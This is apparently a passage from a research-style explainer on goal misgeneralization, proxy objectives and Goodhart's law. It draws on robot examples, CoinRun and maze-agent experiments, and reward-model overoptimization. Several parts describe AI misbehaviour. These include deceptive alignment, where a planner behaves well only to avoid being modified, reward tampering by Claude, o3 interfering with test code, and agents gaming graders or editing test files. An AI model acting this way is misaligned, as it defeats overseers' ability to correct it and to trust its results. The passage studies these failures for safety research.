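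This is the same reasoning as in the red-door example, except that the reward signal is now one of the criteria that training doesn't distinguish. Turner's claim therefore supports the expectation of a proxy. It counts against the reward signal as the robot's search criterion, but leaves open whether the robot will pursue deliveries, green floor or something else.

In 2023, Turner added a note narrowing the 2022 claim to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target* calls for proofs or experiments showing which methods do produce reward optimizers, and cites Gwern, who had argued against Turner that a broad range of them do. One case they disputed was AlphaZero. Turner accepted that reward would be the target if most of the optimization came from searching on the actual reward, but said this wasn't true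 of AlphaZero, whose search relies on a learned evaluation of positions. Gwern replied that a deep enough search reaches the real ends of games, so errors in that evaluation eventually stop mattering and the program pursues the win it was rewarded for. Both positions are consistent with the earlier scoring formula, in which the value estimate matters less as the horizon gets longer.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower form of Turner's claims but points out that researchers are trying to build systems that maximize reward. If methods that produce proxies also produce weaker systems, developers have an incentive to replace those methods.

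Turner originally assumed that an agent would learn to pursue ordinary things long before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may reason about reward, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdrew that part of his argument and said he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards altering its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

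That rate is very low, but it measures only tampering. A model could choose its actions to get reward without changing the code that computes it, and Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

Some readers of the follow-up find literal reward-seeking quite plausible. One compares it to drug addiction and suspects that many people would stimulate their brain's reward system directly if they could do it reliably. Another describes something in between, where models like o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, act as if their aim were to "solve the task", which can include interfering with the code that tests their answers. This commenter doubts that o3 would take over the reward signal itself, or that the tendency extends far beyond certain kinds of coding. "The task" in this sense is closer to what training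 rewarded than to what the developers wanted. If the description is accurate, the inner gap in these models is fairly small on coding tasks, and much of the trouble comes from the gap between the base objective and the intended goal.

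## How the proxy and the goal come apart

A robot that ranks its plans by a proxy works well as long as the proxy and the base objective favour the same plans. Hubinger and colleagues call a planner pseudo-aligned if its search criterion agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it might meet later, and robustly aligned if the criterion agrees in both cases. The two planners behave alike in training, and the kind of change that eventually makes them behave differently depends on why the proxy worked during training.

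### Cleaning robots with the wrong criterion

Hubinger and colleagues sort the possible relationships between the proxy and the goal partly by what causes what, and illustrate several of them with a cleaning robot whose base objective is a clean floor.

Suppose the robot's criterion is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so raising this count also raises the base objective. This is side-effect alignment, because the clean floor is a side effect of what the robot pursues. The alignment fails if the robot becomes able to scatter the dust again after sweeping it up, because it can then keep raising its count by sweeping the same room all day.

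In instrumental alignment, the causation is reversed, so achieving the training objective helps satisfy the robot's criterion. That criterion is now the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In the training homes, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans. If it later has a new option, such as a potted plant whose soil it can vacuum up more quickly, it will leave the floor dirty.

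Both are special cases of a pattern in which some third quantity raises the criterion and the base objective together. Suppose a robot vacuum's criterion is the number of fresh stripes in the carpet. Vacuuming makes stripes and removes dirt, though neither of these causes the other. The correlation breaks when the dust bag is full, because the robot then keeps making stripes but picks up hardly any dirt. Similarly, when the warehouse robot with the green-floor criterion drives to the bay, it puts a parcel in the right place and on green floor, but only until someone repaints the floor.

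A criterion can also differ from the base objective because the network can't represent that objective exactly. Training can then produce at best a close approximation, which Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment. For example, a cleaning robot might track one dirt level per room when the base objective scores every surface. The difference shows in unusual rooms. It also shows when the robot searches more, because it can then find plans that lower the tracked level without cleaning much. A larger network should approximate the base objective better.

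In suboptimality alignment, the robot behaves well because of a mistake. Suppose its criterion is to minimize the total amount of stuff that exists, and its world model wrongly predicts that dirt stops existing once it enters the cleaner. The robot then cleans thoroughly. Training favours the mistake, since a robot with the same criterion and an accurate world model would have no reason to clean. If the robot learns that the dirt only moves into a bag, it stops cleaning, even though nothing in the room has changed.

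More search can have the same effect. A planner might have a simple way to satisfy its criterion that suits the developers and a complicated way that doesn't. It would behave well until it had searched long enough to find the complicated one.

These types overlap. If every training home had a potted plant and the robot never found a plan that used it, then its good behaviour depended on both its limited search and the link between floors and dust. Hubinger and colleagues call their list a basic classification and say that no complete theory exists.

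### Goodhart's law

A proxy can fail because the world changes. A planner also puts pressure on its proxy by searching for whatever scores highest. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

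In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goal, so it belongs with deceptive alignment at the end of this section.

The regressional variant requires only an imperfect measure. If a proxy is the true value plus random error, the plan with the highest score probably has both a high value and a large error in its favour. The earlier planner ranks 1,000 plans by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.6 with true value. If the error is normal and independent of the value, the winning plan scores about 5.4 standard deviations of true value above the average. About 1.9 of that is value and 3.5 is error.

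*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional error with the example of picking a basketball team by height alone, and considers it the easiest variant to deal with because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the planner example, multiplying each plan's lead over the average by 0.36 would give a realistic estimate. The planner would still pick the same plan, because the correction doesn't change the ranking, but this does no harm, since that plan is still much better than average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because regressional error on its own makes a planner overoptimistic but doesn't make a useful proxy harmful.

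Extremal failure is more serious. A relationship that holds for ordinary plans may not hold for the extreme ones that a search picks out. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range originally observed, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and its readings come out too low. In the warehouse, shorter routes might be better until they become so short that the robot has to squeeze between shelves and crushes the parcels. *Embedded Agency* points out that such changes are hard to anticipate because they can come suddenly as a system gets more powerful.

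In the causal variant, the proxy and the value are correlated, but acting on the proxy doesn't affect the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a system that scores answers might learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simpler example of a teacher who changes students' recorded grades, which doesn't improve their learning. A planner is especially prone to this failure because it chooses actions and can therefore change the proxy directly. If a warehouse robot could unroll a green mat beside the shelves, it could satisfy its criterion without delivering any parcels.

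### Why more search makes the gap worse

The proxy's correlation with value may change after a distribution shift, which is a change in the situations the planner encounters. Suppose that in a new warehouse, short routes tend to run through a packing area where people knock parcels to the floor, and the correlation falls from 0.6 to −0.2. The table shows the average value of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above or below the average plan, again assuming normal distributions.

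| Plans ranked | Correlation 0.6, as in training | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 100,000 | 2.63 | 0 | −0.88 |

In training, a planner that ranks 1,000 plans does about twice as well as one that ranks 10, so training is likely to favour the stronger search. After the shift, the stronger search does about twice as much damage. But in the middle column, where the proxy merely stops being informative, the planner does no worse than a robot that picks plans at random. Search does worse than random only if plans that score high on the proxy now tend to have low value.

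More search can also create a shift, even if the building stays the same. Suppose the proxy is accurate except for the 0.1% of plans that it scores highest, which are all bad. A planner that ranks 10 random plans will pick one of these about 1% of the time, and one that ranks 1,000 will pick one about 63% of the time. If the developers train the robot with little time to plan and later give it a faster computer, a fault that hardly affected the training reward could spoil most of its decisions. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ.

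*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks one. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the item most. It describes four ways true quality may change as N grows: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

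In one test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each of a set of maths problems. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of them showed a significant decline in accuracy as the number of answers to choose from grew. When they received only the answer, one of them did best choosing from 4 answers and was correct about 6 percentage points less often when choosing from all 256. In larger public data sets covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

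This is fairly reassuring about reward models and modest amounts of search. But those public sets had only 32 answers per question, too few to reveal a fault in the top 0.1%. The reward models were also trained directly as scorers, which a learned planner's criterion never is.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage search does depends heavily on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the robot ranks routes by predicted deliveries per minute, and its world model occasionally predicts a travel time close to zero. Dividing by that time gives a few routes absurdly high scores, and the search will find those routes.

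Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result about this. Let V be the true value, X the error and V + X the score. If selection accepts only plans that score at least t, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In other words, extremely strict selection ends up with plans of only average value. The theorem has these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
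- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

Under these conditions, a plan with an enormous score is most likely an ordinary plan whose score is far too high. The planner then does no better or worse than if it had chosen a plan at random.

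The harm doesn't arise if the errors are independent of the value and have light enough tails, as normal errors do. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the value also has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average value without limit. For values with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues find that as selection gets stricter, the result approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the best if they have an exponential tail, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

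Whether the proxy's errors are independent of a plan's true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is exactly right about unusually good and unusually bad plans but has large, normally distributed errors for ordinary ones. The errors have light tails and average zero for plans of every value. Yet the highest scores go to ordinary plans, because only their scores can be raised by error. Gui and colleagues show that if normally distributed errors are largest for the worst plans, enough search does worse than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be larger where the value is lower, and stricter selection drives the value of the selected plans to its minimum.

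Developers often try to limit such problems by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities of the original and trained models. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the original behaviour, some policies can earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that behaviour. Such a policy very rarely produces an output whose reward far exceeds its real value. For example, one output in a thousand with a score of a million raises the average by about a thousand. Kwa and colleagues do not prove that training would find these policies.

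Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The first model's scores for random text roughly followed a normal distribution, as did the second model's scores for text from a language model, which suggests light tails. The second model's scores for random text were ambiguous. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true quality can fall when a model optimizes hard for a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and value were not independent in that case. If so, checking only for heavy tails could miss the problem.

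### Competent pursuit and plain failure

People usually worry about planners in particular because a planner that fails still acts competently, like the robot that carries every parcel to the mat by the canteen, whereas heuristics stop working. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as capabilities that generalize while the objective does not. They expect a planner to keep pursuing its criterion after a shift because it computes its behaviour directly from that criterion.

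This contrast is not sharp. The heuristic "steer towards the nearest green floor, and go round anything in the way" would also bring parcels to the mat, without comparing any plans. And a planning robot whose world model broke down in a new building would find no route to the bay or the mat. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

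It may be better to treat the contrast as a difference in odds. Suppose the robot stays skilled in 90% of new buildings if it uses a planner, and in 30% if it uses heuristics. Suppose also that its target is still the right one in 80% of new buildings, whether or not it stays skilled.

| | Delivers to the bay | Delivers to the wrong place | Fails to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 72% | 18% | 10% |
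| Heuristics | 24% | 6% | 70% |

On these made-up figures, the planner is three times as likely to deliver parcels to the right place, which gives developers a good reason to use it. It is also three times as likely to deliver them to the wrong place. The same improvement in skill produces both effects, so making the robot more reliable at finding its way wouldn't remove the competent failures.

The two robots also respond differently to correction. If someone blocks the aisle that leads to the mat, a robot following a simple rule may stop there. A planner with an accurate world model looks for another aisle, because under its criterion the blocked aisle is no different from any other unforeseen layout. This ability to find another route made planning useful in varied environments, so developers can't easily remove it without losing that benefit.

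A plain failure can do more harm than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A robot that drives into a shelf can hurt someone, while one that leaves parcels by the canteen is only a nuisance. Competent pursuit is worse mainly when the wrong outcome is itself harmful, or when nobody notices it because everything seems to be running smoothly.

### From the base objective to the intended goal

The base objective can also diverge from what the developers want, because it is usually a proxy too. Suppose a sensor at the edge of the loading bay adds 1 to the reward whenever an undamaged parcel crosses it on the way in. A normal delivery takes six minutes, so a robot working as intended scores 80 in an eight-hour shift. But the robot can also carry a parcel out of the bay and back in again, which takes one minute. Doing this for the whole shift scores 480 and leaves the orders undelivered.

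A planner whose search criterion matched the base objective perfectly would rank this plan first. The trick is the same as scattering the dust, except that the flaw is now in the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call such results cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. More search makes this problem worse too, since a robot that considers only a few routes from the shelves might never find the trick.

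*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes two successive gaps, in which a trained system falls short of its learning objective and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. Their combined effect depends on how the errors at each step are related. Suppose the search criterion has a correlation of 0.6 with the base objective, which in turn has a correlation of 0.6 with the intended goal. If the errors are unrelated, the criterion's correlation with the intended goal is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the plan that scores best out of 1,000 is about 1.17 standard deviations better than average by the developers' intended goal. If the errors are related, the correlation could be anything from −0.28 to 1.

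At the upper end of that range, the inner gap cancels the outer one. For example, a robot's criterion might be the number of undamaged parcels on green floor at the end of the shift. The robot would then gain nothing by carrying the same parcel in and out, so the flaw in the reward would not hurt the company. If the developers kept training the robot until its criterion matched the sensor's count, the inner gap would close, but the service would get worse.

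### Good behaviour as a means to another end

Hubinger and colleagues regard deceptive alignment as an especially dangerous form of instrumental alignment. A deceptively aligned planner behaves well in training because it predicts that training would otherwise change its criterion. In their example, a robot runs five times on a small grid. Its base objective is to reach corner A, its criterion is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible, and training can change that criterion only after the first two runs. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training makes A its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment requires a criterion that covers what happens after training updates, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues note that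 these conditions may be possible without being likely, and that it is particularly unclear when training would produce a criterion that extends past training updates. They relate deceptive alignment to adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with a different goal breaks the link between a measure and what it was supposed to measure. Here the measure is performance in training, and the developers want it to predict performance in use. More varied training that includes a grey bay can expose a green-floor criterion, but it wouldn't expose a deceptively aligned planner, which would go to the bay in every warehouse where it expected training to correct it.

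## Experiments on misdirected goals and varied training

The first experimental counterparts of the green-floor robot were agents trained to play simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks on randomly generated levels, usually 100,000 per game. In most of the games, some feature of the goal stayed the same throughout training. The researchers then changed that feature and watched what the trained agents did.

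They call the failure they found goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps the skills it learned in training but applies them to something other than what earned the reward. If it gets stuck or acts senselessly instead, they call that a capability failure. Both terms describe behaviour, so either can apply whether the agent is a planner or a set of heuristics.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

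The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because the agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They suspect the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

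Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected every key before opening the last chest |

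The agent's behavior in the maze with a line is a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training mazes were consistent with either goal. In the experiment with keys, the agent treated collecting keys as an end rather than a means. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

The CoinRun network has one output that chooses actions and another that estimates value, and the two learned different proxies. The value estimate was high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, though the value estimate peaked just before the wall. As in the Sokoban network, the value estimate doesn't choose the moves, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from it would have wrongly expected the agent to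 stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent seeks some reward with how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed table of responses. In a trial on artificial paths through a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% chance of coming from a goal-seeker, compared with about 7% for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it can't distinguish a planner from a heuristic that reliably leads to the same place.

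### Failures in other settings

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in a wider range of systems. In one grid game, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes had monsters around nearly all the time. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

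In another grid game, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. Early on, the agent was so bad at chopping that it always benefited from chopping more. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own improvement produced this new situation, since the game itself had not changed.

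In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and accumulated penalties, although its inputs included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It also did worse than when the researchers turned its view upside down, which made it get stuck, because getting stuck usually brings little or no penalty in this game.

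Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens in practice. They asked for more systematic work, and some has followed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The aim is to predict what an agent will pursue in a new environment from how developers trained it, including the order of the training stages.

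### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the top right corner, so the agent had to choose between them.

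The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" fully describes its target. The researchers could predict which way it would go 82.4% of the time from three distances in each maze. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that ranked routes by length would not use straight-line distance, so this looks more like a response to nearby cheese.

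About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 whose values marked the position of the cheese and replaced those values with ones from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different position.

They then set a single number in one of these channels to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

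The network therefore represents a target that someone can move, which researchers did not find in the Sokoban network. This does not show that the network ranks plans, however. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any given square, and the study did not test whether the network compares paths. The network could just as well use the cheese's location in a set of heuristics.

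### Varied layouts and varied cues

Varied training seems to both support and weaken the argument for expecting a misdirected planner. It makes a planner worthwhile, but it also breaks false correlations, so it might eliminate the proxies the planner would otherwise acquire.

Varied training did not prevent a misdirected goal in CoinRun, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The 100,000 levels did differ in terrain and enemies, which forced the agent to learn skills that worked anywhere. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for this failure, which are enough variety to produce robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the reward throughout training. A warehouse robot would meet both conditions if its aisles changed every morning and its loading bay was always green.

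Adding more aisle layouts might even worsen goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model can increase it if the planner's learned reward is systematically biased.

By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the tests, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of every training level, and their agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

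The misdirected goal was harder to remove in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region that could contain the cheese from a single corner square up to a 16 × 16 block. Results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already unreliable at much smaller sizes. The amount of variety needed seems to depend heavily on the task.

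### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels where the proxy and the true goal conflict may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible by the proxy and still do badly by the true goal. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average reward. If that gap can be as large as ε, and α is no greater than ε, training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

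For example, if 10 of 1,000 training warehouses have a grey bay, a robot that heads for green floor can still deliver in 99% of the warehouses. If training requires only 99% success, the robot can keep doing this. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which solutions training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

Their remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible result in a level and the agent's result:

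regret(π, level) = max over π′ of V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

Here V is the expected return under the true goal, π is the agent's policy, and π′ ranges over all policies. Ordinary training raises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax regret training lowers the agent's regret on whatever mix of levels makes that regret largest. The green-floor robot has an average regret of 0.01 but a regret of 1 in every warehouse with a grey bay, so a procedure that selects high-regret levels would keep placing it in those warehouses.

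Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is at most ε below the best achievable under any later mix of the same levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, the ideal policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that ideal therefore has at most ε regret in any level, so its average regret is also at most ε under any mix.

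Training on the levels with the lowest reward would not have the same effect. Those levels could include warehouses where a wall seals off the bay and no robot could deliver anything. Regret is zero in such a warehouse, because the best possible reward is also zero.

They tested this in three grid games that resemble those of Langosco and colleagues. In two of them, agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese normally sits on a dish, about 1% was enough. Methods that favour high-regret levels did better in most cases. The best one also edited levels to create similar ones, and it worked in every game at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

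However, that method calculated the best possible result in each level exactly, which developers usually can't do outside simple games. A practical substitute is the best score the agent has achieved in the level, but this can fail badly. If the green-floor robot has never delivered to a particular grey bay, its best and current scores there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero too. In the keys-and-chests game, where agents rarely get a high score in a distinguishing level by chance, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

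Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) had already shown another weakness of minimax regret in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Learning can stall once the agent reaches the lowest attainable maximum regret, because the procedure keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve on others. They propose a refinement that continues training on those other levels.

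### Features that stay fixed

None of these methods can vary what the developers' level generator doesn't. A warehouse simulator might generate a million aisle layouts, but if it always paints the bay green, no layout distinguishes the bay from green floor, and a search for high-regret levels won't find one that does. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained without any distinguishing levels, their method still helped if its edits could create some, but this requires a generator able to produce them. These methods also depend on the reward being correct in unusual levels, where developers are most likely to have specified it badly.

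Shah and colleagues call features that never change in training "fixed" and point out that there are always many of them. In one of their hypothetical examples, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurant tables for a user who likes to meet friends over dinner. No training conversation happens during a pandemic, so the goals "arrange a meal in a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" lead to the same behavior in training. Some fixed features are hard to list in advance, even though they are obvious in hindsight.

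Proxies that combine several cues are even harder to expose. Suppose developers repaint the bay grey on 2% of mornings and, independently, take down its yellow sign on 2%. This exposes a robot that relies on only the floor or only the sign. But a robot that heads for either a green floor or a yellow sign fails only when both are missing. That happens on 0.04% of mornings, so it would probably never happen in 1,000 mornings of training. Putting green mats and yellow signs in other parts of the building would expose this robot much sooner, but the developers would have to think of doing that.

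*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of unidentifiability "goal-environment ambiguity". Developers could ask a person to resolve it. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm that processes unfamiliar CoinRun levels without receiving any reward, then generates two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin and the agent trained further on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary and its designers work for the company that owns it, so this result needs independent confirmation.

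### Recovering a reward from two environments

Even if training doesn't determine what an agent pursues, an observer might find out by watching it in more than one environment. Working out a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that two environments are enough under a certain condition.

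They assume that the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. It therefore takes every action with some probability, and better actions with higher probability. If Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability of taking it, and λ is the size of the bonus, then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s))

With λ = 1, a robot that turns left 88% of the time and right 12% of the time values turning left about 2 units more. But Q combines the immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next, and a single environment can't separate them. The robot might get a reward for turning left, or only for the delivery that turning left makes possible. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any values v(s) for the states and find exactly one reward function f that fits them and the observed behaviour:

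f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The agent's behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom in the reward function remain undetermined.

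In a second environment, the same actions lead to different places. The value of what follows changes, but the immediate reward doesn't, so comparing the two can separate them. The environments have to differ enough. In precise terms, if two functions u and w satisfy

u(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) u(s′) = w(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w(s′)

for every state and action, then at least one of them must be constant. The subscripts refer to the two environments. When this condition holds, the two sets of behaviour determine the reward function up to an added constant, which has no effect on what the agent does.

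This is a strong result, but its assumptions would be very hard to meet with a trained network. The observer must know the exact probability of every action in every state, both sets of transition probabilities, the discounts and λ. Because the formula uses logarithms, even small errors in the probabilities of rare actions matter. Mistaking 0.1% for 0.01% shifts the estimated value by 2.3λ. The agent must also behave optimally for the same reward function in both environments. The maze network doesn't seem to do this, since its target depended on the maze.

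Both environments must also have the same states. If every state with a loading bay has a green floor and no other state does, "at the bay" and "on green floor" are the same function of the state. An observer could use the theorem to recover that function, but not to predict what the robot will do at a bay with a grey floor. For an observer who can design the environments, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method in which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The observer would still have to think of including a bay with a grey floor.

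### Language-model agents

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it tended to reply "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question", which had worked in every example. Gopher learned this behaviour from the prompt, without any change to its parameters, so it is only an analogue of a proxy that arises in training.

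Some more recent evidence concerns the base objective as much as any inner criterion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. If the evaluators' approval was the reward, the systems did what training rewarded. The report accordingly classes this as a misspecified goal and uses the CoinRun agent as its example of a misgeneralized one.

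*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness. It adds that even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone notices. For instance, if such a difference had an independent 1% chance of altering each of an agent's decisions, the chance of at least one altered decision in a 200-decision task would be 87%.

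Goals can also generalize too widely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes work on emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow kind of data, such as harmful advice or examples of reward hacking, makes a language model misbehave in many unrelated ways. The training examples themselves are bad, and their influence spreads surprisingly far, whereas in CoinRun the training reward was correct but the agent learned to pursue something that happened to go with it.

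Agents may also plan to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents in a security test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked. Such behaviour could come from a learned criterion that favours high scores, or from the model's reasoning about that particular test.

### What written reasoning can reveal

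Reasoning models write out plans and compare them, and this text may well help developers identify the criterion a model uses to choose among them. If a model writes that it will change the test file because the grader checks nothing else, and then does so, developers have learned something important. But a model that writes nothing like this may still be choosing plans for the same kind of reason.

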